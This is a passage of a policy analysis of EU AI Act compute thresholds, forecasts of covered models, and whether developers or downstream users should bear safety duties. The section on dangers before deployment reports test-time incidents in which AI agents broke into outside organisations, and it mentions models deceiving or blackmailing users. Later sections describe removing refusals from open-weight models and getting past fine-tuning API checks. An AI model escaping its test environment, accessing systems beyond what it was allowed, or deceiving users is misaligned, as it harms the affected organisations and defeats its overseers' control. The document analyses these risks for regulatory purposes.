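The European Commission should have a better count than any outsider, because it receives the providers' notifications. Article 52 requires it to publish a list of systemic-risk models, but the list does not appear to be public yet. Once it is, outsiders can quickly count the companies by grouping the models by provider. The list would include models the Commission has designated, which estimates of training compute cannot identify. It could still be incomplete if a provider wrongly decided that its model was below the threshold and did not notify the Commission, or if the Commission withheld details to protect trade secrets.

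Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten companies in the United States are at the frontier. Epoch's list suggests a similar number, since seven of its 12 developers are American, or six without Inflection. But Ball and Ramakrishnan were judging which companies compete at the frontier, not which have crossed the state laws' threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

Only two models on Epoch's list exceed 10^26 FLOP. Epoch puts xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26, one of its more precise estimates. Its figure for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26, is among the least precise, with a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Based on public estimates as of mid-2025, xAI was therefore likely a frontier developer under the state laws' definition, and Anthropic was possibly one.

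The number is probably higher now. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If OpenAI's largest training run grew fivefold a year from then on, it passed 10^26 FLOP within four months. Large developers must also meet a revenue test, so a count of frontier developers gives only an upper limit on the number of large ones. The disclosure statements that large developers must file in New York and Illinois should eventually replace such estimates.

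## Forecasts of how many models will be covered, and ways to move the threshold

A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year because developers keep training larger ones. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast about 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, five times as many as Epoch AI had found by mid-2025. Critics of the European threshold use such forecasts to argue for raising or replacing it. However, the number of companies with duties could grow much more slowly than the number of models.

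### How Kumar and Manning make their forecast

Kumar and Manning estimate how much computation AI developers will have, then work out how many models of each size it could train. Their data are 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch's database of notable models. They leave out 2024 because the database was still missing many of that year's smaller models. The forecast has four steps:

1. They project the total compute used for AI. The compute used to train the models in the database grew 6.3 times a year, while a separate forecast by Romeo Dean puts the growth of all AI computing at 3.4 times a year. They give Dean's figure three times as much weight, which produces a median growth rate of 4.1. They admit that the weighting is subjective.
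2. They assume that developers spend 40% of this compute on training models they release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to research experiments, answering users' requests and other work.
3. They assign between 5% and 50% of the training compute to the year's largest run. GPT-3 took 46% in 2020, while the largest model of 2022 took only 15%.
4. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In the 2017–2023 data, each tenfold increase in model size brings roughly a tenfold increase in the compute spent on models of that size. Models within one order of magnitude of the largest therefore receive about 90% of the compute, those in the next band down 9%, and so on.

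Suppose developers use 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in a year for all purposes, and 40% of that, or 10^27 FLOP, goes to training released models. If the largest run takes a fifth of the training compute, it uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The top band then runs from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and a total of 9 × 10^26 FLOP is used to train models in this band. A typical model in the band takes about 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the geometric mean of the band's limits, so there is enough compute for 14 models. Kumar and Manning also use the geometric mean in a simplified example of their own.

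The next band has a tenth of the compute, but each of its models also uses a tenth as much, so it contains 14 models too. If their training compute is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about four exceed 10^25 FLOP. With the 14 in the top band, about 18 new models are above the European threshold.

If total compute grows 4.1 times and the shares stay the same, the following year's largest training run uses 8.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The top band again has 14 models, but 13 of the 14 in the second band also exceed 10^25 FLOP, so 27 new models pass the threshold. A year later, 36 do. The number of new models above the threshold rises by about nine each year because the largest runs keep growing while the threshold stays fixed.

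The result depends heavily on the share of training compute that goes to the largest run. If that share were 5% instead of 20%, about 40 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP in the first year, and if it were 50%, about ten would. A low share means that many developers can train at the largest scale. Kumar and Manning expect more companies to do this, so their simulation gives more weight to lower shares for 2025 to 2028.

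### The results, and a rival forecast

Kumar and Manning ran the simulation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| Threshold | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 23 (18–27) | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
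| 10^26 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

The median forecasts for the 10^25 FLOP threshold imply 22 new models in 2025, then 32, 40 and 48 over the next three years. As in the worked example, the number of new models rises by eight to ten each year. The total therefore grows faster than linearly but more slowly than exponentially, and its annual growth rate falls from 96% to 41%.

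Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published a month later, bases its forecast on investment instead. It projects how much companies will spend on chips for the largest training run, how many notable models will appear each year and how many of those will come close to the largest in compute. Its median forecast is about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. The figures for 2026 and 2027 are close to Kumar and Manning's, but Epoch's forecast reaches 80 models a year earlier than theirs.

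Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database, so their agreement on the early years is weaker evidence than if they had used separate data. Epoch AI's forecast also depends heavily on its assumptions about investment and competition. In its conservative scenario, where spending stalls and only one or two developers keep up, 61 models exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030, compared with 528 in its aggressive scenario.

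### How well the forecast holds up

Kumar and Manning checked their method against the observed numbers for 2020 to 2023, all of which fell within its 90% intervals. At the end of 2023, for example, the database had 19 models above 10^24 FLOP, while the method gave a median of 22 and an interval of 13 to 44. The database had four models above 10^25 FLOP, the same as the median prediction.

This test shows only that the simulation can reproduce the past, because the method already used data from the same years. The intervals are also wide, and 2023 was the only one of the four years in which any model exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

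The database also leaves out many smaller models because they are less likely than models near the frontier to meet its conditions for inclusion. In 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models likely to exceed 10^23 FLOP, but fewer than half counted as notable. By 2028, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP may be a hundred times smaller than the largest, so the forecast for that threshold could miss many models.

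Kumar and Manning tested a possible correction, which gives smaller models a larger share of the compute. In the stronger version, the median for 2028 rises from 165 to 359, with an interval of 205 to 637. Changing the weights on the two growth rates matters less and moves the median to between 150 and 195. (The paper prints identical results for two other, quite different tests, so one of those tables is probably a mistake.)

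Newer data on chip sales suggest that growth of 4.1 times a year may be too high an estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. That is close to the 2.25 that Dean assumed for the world's stock of AI computing power. Dean reached 3.4 by also assuming that the share of that stock in use for AI rises 50% a year, while Kumar and Manning based their 4.1 on the historical trend. Sales figures don't show how intensively companies use their chips. But if total compute grew only 2.5 times a year, the number of new models above the threshold in the worked example would rise by about six a year instead of nine.

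Few observed counts are recent enough to test the forecast. Epoch AI had identified 33 models by mid-2025, close to the 34 that is halfway between the forecast's medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. Epoch could not rule out 22 more, and including them would bring the count to 55, well above the forecast. For 10^26 FLOP, Epoch's list has two models, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, makes three. This is the bottom of the forecast's interval for the end of 2025, but the count may be missing models because some developers had stopped publishing enough information to estimate their models' compute.

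No reliable public count exists for 2026, so the forecast of 77 models remains untested.

### Why 77 models could mean 10 companies or 40

A company with one model above 10^25 FLOP is already in the strictest tier, and its next ten models add none to the number of companies. The same 77 models could therefore belong to very different industries, as in this invented comparison:

| | 10 developers | 40 developers |
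|---|---|---|
| Most active developers | 3 with 12 models each | 3 with 9 models each |
| Middle group | 6 with 6 models each | 13 with 2 models each |
| Least active developers | 1 with 5 models | 24 with 1 model each |
| Total | 77 models | 77 models |

The chairs of the Code's safety chapter assumed there would be 5 to 15 companies. A total of 10 developers would be within that range, but 40 would be far above it, and most of the 40 would have only one model each.

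Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 33 models from 12 developers, an average of 2.75 each. At that ratio, 77 models would belong to 28 developers. But the ratio could easily rise, because leading developers train new models often, or fall, because cheaper computing brings in companies with a single model.

The forecast also counts every model released, including those since withdrawn, so its total can never fall. The number of companies could still shrink as some merge, leave the EU market or stop training large models. Epoch AI lists forecasting the number of developers as future research. Until someone does this, the projected rise in models is evidence that the Commission will have more models to supervise, but much weaker evidence of how widely the strictest duties will spread.

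### Thresholds that move with the largest models

A frontier-relative threshold avoids the steady growth in coverage because it rises with the largest training run. In an example from Kumar and Manning, a regulator would identify the largest existing model at the start of each three-month period. Extra duties would apply to any model trained during that period with at least a tenth of that model's training compute. If the largest model had taken 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold for the period would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

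Their median forecast for such a threshold is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with 90% intervals from 6 to 35. A threshold at about a third of the largest training run would cover 6 to 8 new models a year, and one at about a thirtieth would cover 20 to 24. The worked example shows why these numbers hardly change from year to year. Its top band contained 14 models every year, however large the largest run became.

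A frontier-relative threshold would also have covered fewer companies in mid-2025. A threshold of a tenth of Grok-3's compute would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that six models exceeded this, from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Eight other models on the list have no numerical estimate, but all come from Google or OpenAI. The other seven developers on the list, including Mistral AI and Nvidia, would have had no model above the threshold. Meta would have qualified only because of Llama 4 Behemoth, which it was still training.

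The main objection is that a model's danger may depend on what it can do rather than how far it is behind the best model. Suppose a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. If the largest training run has used 5 × 10^26 FLOP and that figure grows 4.1 times a year, it will pass 2 × 10^27 in about a year. From then on, a new model trained with the same compute as the first would be exempt from the duties even though it could give the same guidance. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the choice between the two kinds of threshold depends partly on whether danger comes from a model's absolute or relative capability.

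A supporter of the relative threshold could reply that by then many models would give the same guidance, so one more would add little risk, and that governments would have had time to prepare. This is more convincing for harms that people can counter, such as software flaws they can fix, than for a biological virus. A criminal needs only one model with weak safeguards, and the developers most recently released from the duties would have the least reason to maintain their safeguards.

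The AI Act is closer to the relative view because it measures high-impact capabilities against the most advanced models. A model can therefore leave the class when other models improve. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) interprets Article 51 as requiring a model both to have high-impact capabilities and to present a systemic risk as the Act defines it.

A relative threshold has practical problems too. The regulator has to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may keep secret, and an estimate three times too high makes the threshold three times too high. One very large run can also exempt everyone else from the extra duties. If one company trained a model with 10^28 FLOP while its rivals were at 10^27, the threshold would rise from 10^26 to 10^27. A rival's next model, at 8 × 10^26, would then be exempt. Fixing the threshold for three months at a time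 gives developers some certainty, but a large training run can take longer.

### Raising the European threshold

In their July 2025 statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the chairs of the Code's safety chapter warned of estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They gave the European Commission four ways to respond:

- update the threshold
- give providers a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption of systemic risk
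- explore thresholds based on factors other than compute, including capabilities
- issue enforcement priorities stating that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities

The chairs did not propose a new figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. The higher threshold would match the figure in the American state laws, so developers could use one number in both places. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, but the Act contains no formula for adjusting it automatically.

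Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply that raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, would reduce the number of models above it at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24. But they expect 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, so the higher threshold would then cover about as many models as the lower one would two years earlier. The Commission would have to raise the threshold about fourfold every year to keep it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run.

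The effect of raising the threshold also depends on when it is raised. In July 2025, Henry Papadatos wrote in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* that 10^25 FLOP captured all the frontier models of the day. On public estimates, a threshold of 10^26 would have left out every OpenAI, Google and Meta model that had a numerical estimate. The largest models have probably grown enough since then to make this less of a problem, but the Commission would need the developers' own figures to be sure.

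The strongest case against raising the threshold is that developers need less and less training compute to reach the same capabilities. Epoch AI cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. After three years, a developer could match a model that originally took 10^25 FLOP with 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP at the slow rate or 6.7 × 10^22 at the fast one, both of which are below even the existing threshold.

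Extra computation when a model is used can also make up for less training, and none of the threshold rules that *Beyond Training* (2026) examines bases duties on that computation. A higher training threshold would therefore cover fewer of the models that rely on it.

These arguments are about models that the threshold already misses or will soon miss. They show that raising the threshold makes the Commission more dependent on finding dangerous models below it, but they don't show that every model above 10^25 FLOP deserves the strictest duties. A mediocre model trained inefficiently with 2 × 10^25 FLOP doesn't become more dangerous just because a better one was trained with a tenth of the compute.

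ESM3, a model that designs proteins, is a test of that approach. It took 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could designate it anyway, because it was a state-of-the-art model in its field and the Act allows designation at any level of compute. It is harder to show that a protein model is general-purpose at all, since the Commission usually tests for the ability to generate language, images or video. Only designation can bring ESM3 into the strictest tier, whether the threshold is 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

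### Classifying models by capability

A capability test would address the weakness of compute directly by measuring what a model can do. In one of six studies by outside experts that the Joint Research Centre published in October 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues propose comparing a model's combined benchmark score with that of a reference model. Their method starts from a varied set of general benchmarks, such as GPQA-diamond (difficult science questions) and HumanEval (programming).

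Models that do well on one such benchmark tend to do well on the others. Hobbhahn and colleagues weight the benchmarks using principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. A model whose weighted score reaches that of the authority's reference model has high-impact capabilities.

In a simplified example, three benchmarks are weighted at 50%, 30% and 20%. A new model scores 60, 80 and 90, for a total of 72. If the reference model's total is 75, the new model stays out of the strictest tier. If the authority had chosen a weaker reference model with a total of 70, the new model would be in that tier. The weights are set statistically, but the study leaves the choice of threshold to the authority as a matter of law, policy and risk.

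A group of experts from several disciplines would oversee the choice of benchmarks. Updating the benchmarks every six months is essential because a benchmark stops being useful once all the leading models score close to 100%.

Another limitation of general benchmarks is that they measure broad ability, while some dangers depend on narrow knowledge. A model with average scores in mathematics and programming could still know a great deal about viruses. Tests for specific dangers would catch more of these cases, but nobody can write a test for a danger they haven't thought of. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how governments could pause AI development, rejects capability tests as the main trigger for this reason and proposes using them to adjust the compute threshold over time.

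The European Commission could do the same. Suppose that in one of the six-monthly reviews, no model trained with less than 4 × 10^25 FLOP reached the reference model's level. The Commission could then raise the compute threshold to 4 × 10^25 FLOP. If several smaller models reached that level in the next review, the Commission could lower the threshold again or designate those models individually. Developers would still know before training whether they were likely to have extra duties.

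The Commission could give such a test legal force without a new law, because Article 51 of the Act, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires it to supplement benchmarks and indicators by delegated act.

### Quick exemptions, lighter duties or wider coverage

If the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP, exemptions could remove the weaker models from the strictest tier. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for 2026 is 32 new models above 10^25 FLOP, 15 of them within one order of magnitude of the largest. Providers of the other 17 could plausibly argue for an exemption because their models are well behind the frontier. By 2028, the number of such models would be 33 a year.

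That would strain a procedure that Article 52 in the European Commission's text reserves for exceptional cases. Because the Commission has no deadline for decisions, providers could spend months carrying out duties that it later lifts. A published reference model would make most of these decisions quick, since providers and the Commission could see in advance whether a model reached the required level.

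Another approach is to keep weaker models in the tier but ask less of their providers. Kumar and Manning suggest making duties more proportionate for less risky models. The Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, already partly does this. It ties the detail of a provider's assessments and reports to the level of risk, and it does not require providers to repeat an assessment that is still appropriate. A company whose new model closely resembles its previous one could reuse much of its earlier work.

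The chairs' proposed enforcement priorities would go further, because a provider whose model is far behind the frontier would have little to assess if the duties covered only risks specific to the frontier. The Commission could publish these priorities faster than it could change the threshold. But they would not change the law, and a later Commission could withdraw them. A provider that had relied on them might then have an old model with no safety assessment.

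Finally, the Commission could let the strictest tier grow. This has some appeal if algorithms keep improving, because a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2028 will probably be much more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2023. The AI Office would also learn about many models it might otherwise overlook. But it would need more staff, and companies with unremarkable models would have to do work meant for the leading developers.

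Combining these options looks better than using any one of them. The 10^25 threshold could still determine which providers must notify the Commission, while a capability test could determine which of those providers have the full duties. Under the median forecasts for 2026, the AI Office would receive notifications for about 32 new models and concentrate on perhaps 15. The Commission could come close to this under the existing procedure if it decided on exemptions quickly, but a formal notification-only tier would probably require amending the Act.

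### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission has not changed the threshold, although a review was among its priorities for 2026. The Digital Omnibus amended other parts of the Act in July, and in September *Beyond Training* still listed 10^25 FLOP as the threshold.

According to the Joint Research Centre, its work with the outside experts informed the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which explain how a provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk. As far as is publicly known, the capability test is still a proposal.

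The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission's scientific panel of 60 independent experts has held its first meeting, and that the AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. The panel's alerts about models below the threshold would matter more if the threshold rose.

The chairs had also asked for a foresight unit, because they found that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for following frontier AI developments. Uuk reports that on 16 November 2026, the AI Office presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Act's advisory forum. Regular updates of the threshold would need this kind of monitoring. For now, a company planning a training run for 2027 has to work with the threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

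## Whether the original developer is the right party to hold responsible

Moving a threshold changes how many developers have the heaviest duties. It doesn't explain why developers should have them at all, instead of the companies that use their models. The usual argument has four premises:

1. Some dangerous properties of a model arise in training.
2. The developer knows more about those properties than anyone else.
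3. The developer can reduce the danger at the lowest cost.
4. A correction to the model protects every product that relies on it.

If all four claims are true, the original developer should bear the main duty. Each claim is true of only some risks, so the argument justifies placing duties on the developer for some risks but not all.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The third premise draws on accident law. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost, which may not be the party most people would blame.

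Suppose 2,000 companies have built products on a model that will explain how to make a nerve agent. Each could spend $50,000 on filters and tests, for a total of $100 million, but a criminal would still only need to find one company that did the work badly. If the developer could train the model to refuse and check the result for $3 million, it would be the cheapest cost avoider.

Suppose the same model misreads an abbreviation that one hospital uses in its patient records. The hospital could discover this by having a pharmacist check a few hundred of the model's summaries, whereas the developer would have to learn the abbreviations of every hospital that uses the model. Here the hospital is the cheapest cost avoider, even though the error comes from the model.

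Calabresi was writing about who should pay after an accident, while the AI Act requires precautions before one. The prospect of paying compensation may be enough to make a company careful. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers this approach for companies that modify models, with governments clarifying how tort law (the law on compensation for harm) applies to them. The approach works less well for the largest harms, which is a reason to require precautions in advance. A company with $20 million can't pay for $1 billion in damage, so it has less reason to prevent the damage than society does.

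### Dangers that arise before a model has users

The testing incidents of 2026 support the first premise. OpenAI's agents were being tested when they broke into Hugging Face, and so was the Anthropic model that gained access to three outside organisations. No customer was involved in either case, so a law regulating only the uses of AI would have had no user to hold responsible.

Poor isolation of the test environment may have contributed to the damage as well as training, since a model that does no damage in a well-isolated environment may do some in a badly isolated one. The developer normally controls both the training and the test, so it is the right party to hold responsible in either case. Responsibility is less clear when an outside evaluator runs the test. Better defences at the organisations affected might also have helped, but every organisation with an internet connection would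 need them, and none would know which models were under test.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect other dangers, such as a tendency to deceive people, to arise during training if at all. Users would struggle to detect such a tendency, and a model might defraud or blackmail them. When Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote in 2025, the evidence came from early experiments, and experts disagreed about whether models would behave the same way outside them. The 2026 incidents are firmer evidence because they affected real organisations, but they show unauthorised access rather than deception of users.

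Dangerous abilities can also appear after training. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 study of ways to improve a finished model, such as teaching it to use a search engine or having it write several answers and choose the best. Most of these techniques improved benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

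### What a developer can know about a hospital or a bank

A developer knows what data it used, how the model performed in tests and which requests it trained the model to refuse. A hospital that uses the model to summarise patient records can't easily find out any of this. But the hospital knows its patients, its record-keeping and how its doctors use the summaries.

The developer's knowledge and the user's can both matter for the same error. *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) describes a model trained mainly on English-language medical literature from North American hospitals. If rural clinics in sub-Saharan Africa use it to analyse their records, the language, illnesses and treatments may differ from those in the training data, making the model less reliable. The developer knows which hospitals the data came from and the clinics know their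 own patients, so neither can predict the errors well without the other's information.

When a bank uses a model to assess loan applications, the developer can use invented applications to test whether the model treats men and women differently. But the developer can't see the bank's files, from which the bank could learn that its self-employed customers submit unusual proof of income, that the model gives them low scores, and that those who got loans anyway repaid them as reliably as everyone else.

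Developers can learn something from how people use their models. At a meeting in July 2026, the AI Office told signatories of the Code of Practice that providers can analyse actual use as part of their monitoring after release and include the results in their systemic risk assessment, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026). A developer that runs the model on its own servers could notice thousands of people asking about the same toxin. It would rarely find out whether a hospital patient received the wrong drug, and it sees nothing if the hospital runs its own copy of an open model.

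The table applies the second and third premises to five dangers. The judgements follow from the examples above and are not legal rules.

| Danger | Best placed to discover it | Best placed to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The model explains how to make a biological weapon | Developer | Developer |
| The model breaks out of a test environment | Developer | Developer |
| A summary leaves out an allergy because of a local abbreviation | Hospital | Hospital and software firm |
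| A loan tool underrates self-employed applicants | Bank | Bank and software firm |
| An AI agent pays a forged invoice | Company that gave it access to payments | That company and the developer |

The first two rows are close to the AI Act's idea of systemic risk, and the next two fall mostly under its high-risk rules. The last row is harder to assign because the developer can make the model better at recognising a fraudulent instruction, but the company that built the agent chose to let the agent send money without human approval.

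### One correction for every product

The fourth premise is strongest for models that developers keep on their own servers. Williams and colleagues report that Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from more than 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of the year. A correction to one of those models could reach thousands of products without any action by the companies that sell them. Regulators would also have far fewer companies to supervise if they focused on the original developers. Hugging Face alone hosted over 900,000 models by early 2025, and many seemed to be modified versions of others.

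However, a correction that protects one product can damage another. If a developer trains a model to refuse all questions about software vulnerabilities, criminals lose a source of help, but so do security firms that use the model to protect their clients. Williams and colleagues warn that strict upstream duties could lead developers to restrict their models too much. The developer could give vetted security firms a less restricted version, but it would then need to know about its customers' work, which is what it knows least about.

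### Regulating uses instead

A use-based law places duties on whoever uses AI for a particular purpose, such as lending or recruitment. Supporters argue that this leaves developers free to experiment. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such laws can be more burdensome than rules for developers, because many more companies use AI than develop it.

The main example is House Bill 1709, which Texas legislators considered until March 2025. The bill covered developers, distributors and business users of AI systems whose decisions materially affect a person's access to services or opportunities, such as insurance, education and employment. All of them would have had to write risk management plans and assessments of each system's impact. Legislators in at least a dozen states have proposed the same basic framework.

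The bill defined a decision very broadly, including smaller steps that could affect whom an employer hired as well as the final choice. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest an employer might have needed an impact assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. Using a language model to draft the job description might also have counted. Their example is a small business, and by their own account the bill exempted small businesses that use AI, but larger employers would still have faced the problem.

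They also make two general objections. Legislators can't foresee all the uses of a general-purpose model, so rules about uses tend to lock existing ways of working into law. And if every use needs a formal assessment, senior managers will decide how a company adopts AI, which discourages ordinary employees from experimenting. Much of a new technology's benefit comes from those experiments.

HB 1709 is evidence against broad use-based laws more than against use-based regulation itself. A bill that covered only final decisions on loans, insurance claims and hiring would avoid the social media problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that assessments might be reasonable when a bank or insurer uses AI for such decisions, and that some use-based rules may be justified. Their objection to relying on use-based rules for frontier risks is stronger, because a rule for lenders or employers could not have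 prevented the testing incidents.

Frazier and Reddie argue for regulating AI by context because a system's risk depends mostly on its training data, its purpose and the people who use it. They compare this to driving. A large pickup truck is more powerful than a small Fiat, but experienced drivers taking pickups through a city at 10 miles per hour are less dangerous than teenagers driving Fiats at 90. Traffic law therefore sets the same speed limits for both vehicles.

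The comparison with drivers fits the hospital and the bank better than it fits a model that breaks into other organisations during a test, which is more like a car leaving the factory without a driver. Even where traffic law holds drivers responsible, manufacturers must meet safety standards, because drivers can't be expected to inspect their own brakes.

Frazier and Reddie's own proposal depends on upstream companies. They want developers to disclose which subjects the training data covers, where it came from, how old it is and how the model performs on bias tests. An industry body or a government agency would then rate the model's suitability for particular uses, much as the video game industry rates games by age. They also argue that biases and other weaknesses are typically "baked in" during initial training and that fine-tuning can only partly correct them. This supports the first premise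 and means that a hospital can't manage its own risks without the developer's help. They oppose using compute as the main basis for regulation but accept that it could trigger closer scrutiny.

The AI Act already combines the two approaches, with separate duties for models and for high-risk uses. According to *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a 2025 paper by Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), the Act originally placed most of the responsibility on the companies that provide finished AI systems. Legislators added the rules for models after ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations.

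### Open weights and removable safeguards

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can change them. Williams and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers cheaply removed the refusals from open models while preserving most of the models' abilities. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident, as fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data did in another experiment.

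Once a model's weights are published, the developer can no longer correct every copy, so the fourth premise fails. A company that modifies the model may be better placed to reduce the danger, since with the weights it can test the model more thoroughly than an API customer could. But a legal duty to test won't stop a criminal who wants to remove the model's refusals. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines allow a free and open-source licence to contain reasonable safety restrictions, but someone planning an attack will ignore those too.

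The developer is therefore the cheapest cost avoider only before it publishes the weights. At that point it can test the model with the refusals removed, as a criminal would use it, and keep the weights private if the result is too dangerous. The developer has little reason to withhold a model that gives no more help than a textbook when its safeguards are removed. But if the model could guide a novice through making a virus, training it to refuse protects nobody once the weights are public, because a criminal can remove the refusals.

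Keeping the weights private reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. Williams and colleagues describe a study in which researchers used OpenAI's API to fine-tune GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions. The researchers got past the checks on both the training data and the model's answers. But the developer can still withdraw the modified model and improve the checks for all its customers.

### Products that add tools and autonomy

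A company can make a model more dangerous without changing its weights. Suppose a start-up writes software, which developers call scaffolding, that connects a model to a browser and to a company's email and bank account, and lets it work for hours without supervision. The model can now make payments that it could previously only suggest.

The start-up chose the agent's tools and limits, so it can reduce many of the risks most easily. For example, it could require human approval for payments above €500, which the model's developer can't impose on every product. Meyers and colleagues argue that such agents make much of the risk depend on how they are deployed, and that they don't fit neatly into either the Act's rules for models or its rules for high-risk systems.

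The developer still has an important role because it knows in advance that customers will build agents. It can test the model with common tools, publish the results and train the model to resist malicious instructions on web pages, but it can't test every combination of tools customers might choose. It would be reasonable to hold the developer responsible for the dangers of ordinary tools, such as browsers, and the start-up responsible for those of unusual access, such as access to the bank account.

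### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

The European Commission has set a figure for only one of the hard cases, further training by another company. Its July 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies another's model as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

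Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the limit for modifying it is about 1.3 × 10^25. Suppose a hospital group fine-tunes all of the model's parameters on 2 billion tokens of medical text:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^9) ≈ 4.9 × 10^21 FLOP

This is about 0.013% of the original compute and would cost about $5,500 at $2 per chip-hour. The hospital group does not become the provider. To reach a third of the original compute, it would have to train the model on about 5.2 trillion tokens, which would cost about $14 million.

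The limit depends on the original model's size because training a larger model on the same text takes more compute. Under a fixed limit, the same modification would count as minor for a small model and major for a large one.

If the modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the Commission replaces the limit with a third of the relevant legal threshold. The new limit is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore give its customers extra duties. Suppose a company used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B. It would be well below the limit if it knew the original compute, but if the developer had kept that figure secret and the company couldn't estimate it, the company would count as a provider.

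If the original model did not have systemic risk, the modifier documents only its changes, and its copyright policy and training summary cover only the data it added. If the original did have systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and carry out all the systemic-risk duties, possibly without the original developer's test results.

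The rule applies only to companies other than the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that further training by the original provider never creates a new model, however much compute it uses. It isn't always obvious who has modified a model. When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the developer still holds the weights, which the Commission considers a potentially important factor in deciding who modified it.

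### What the one-third rule misses

The rule measures how much work a company has done on a model, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the result is. Removing a model's refusals takes far less compute than the rule's limit of a third of the model's training compute, and adding tools may take no training at all. The European Commission expected few modifications to reach the limit in 2025 and described the rule as mainly preparation for the future.

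The Commission holds anyone who makes large changes to a model responsible for them, partly because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such changes will affect systemic risk. This implies that the Commission expects the original provider to consider smaller changes in its own risk assessment, including the removal of refusals, which takes little compute.

Two companies that modify a model in turn can also each stay below the one-third limit while exceeding it together. Suppose the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and each company adds 8 × 10^24. The first company's addition is 27% of the original compute. The second's is 21% of the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP already used to train the model it received. Together they have added 53% of the original compute.

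A similar gap exists just below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If a company adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. But the company added only 22% of the original compute, so it isn't the provider under the one-third test, and the original developer never trained a model above the threshold. The one-third figure is only an indication, so the Commission could still hold the company responsible by showing that the model's capabilities or risks had changed significantly.

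Williams and colleagues recommend that rules for upstream developers include some duty to reduce the risks from later modifications. They also recommend that governments prepare targeted duties, such as testing a modified model for new dangerous capabilities, for downstream developers who could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. They acknowledge that confirmed cases of harm from modified models are surprisingly scarce, perhaps because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm. This scarcity favours a narrow rule over one that covers hundreds of thousands of modified models.

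### Measuring the change in behaviour

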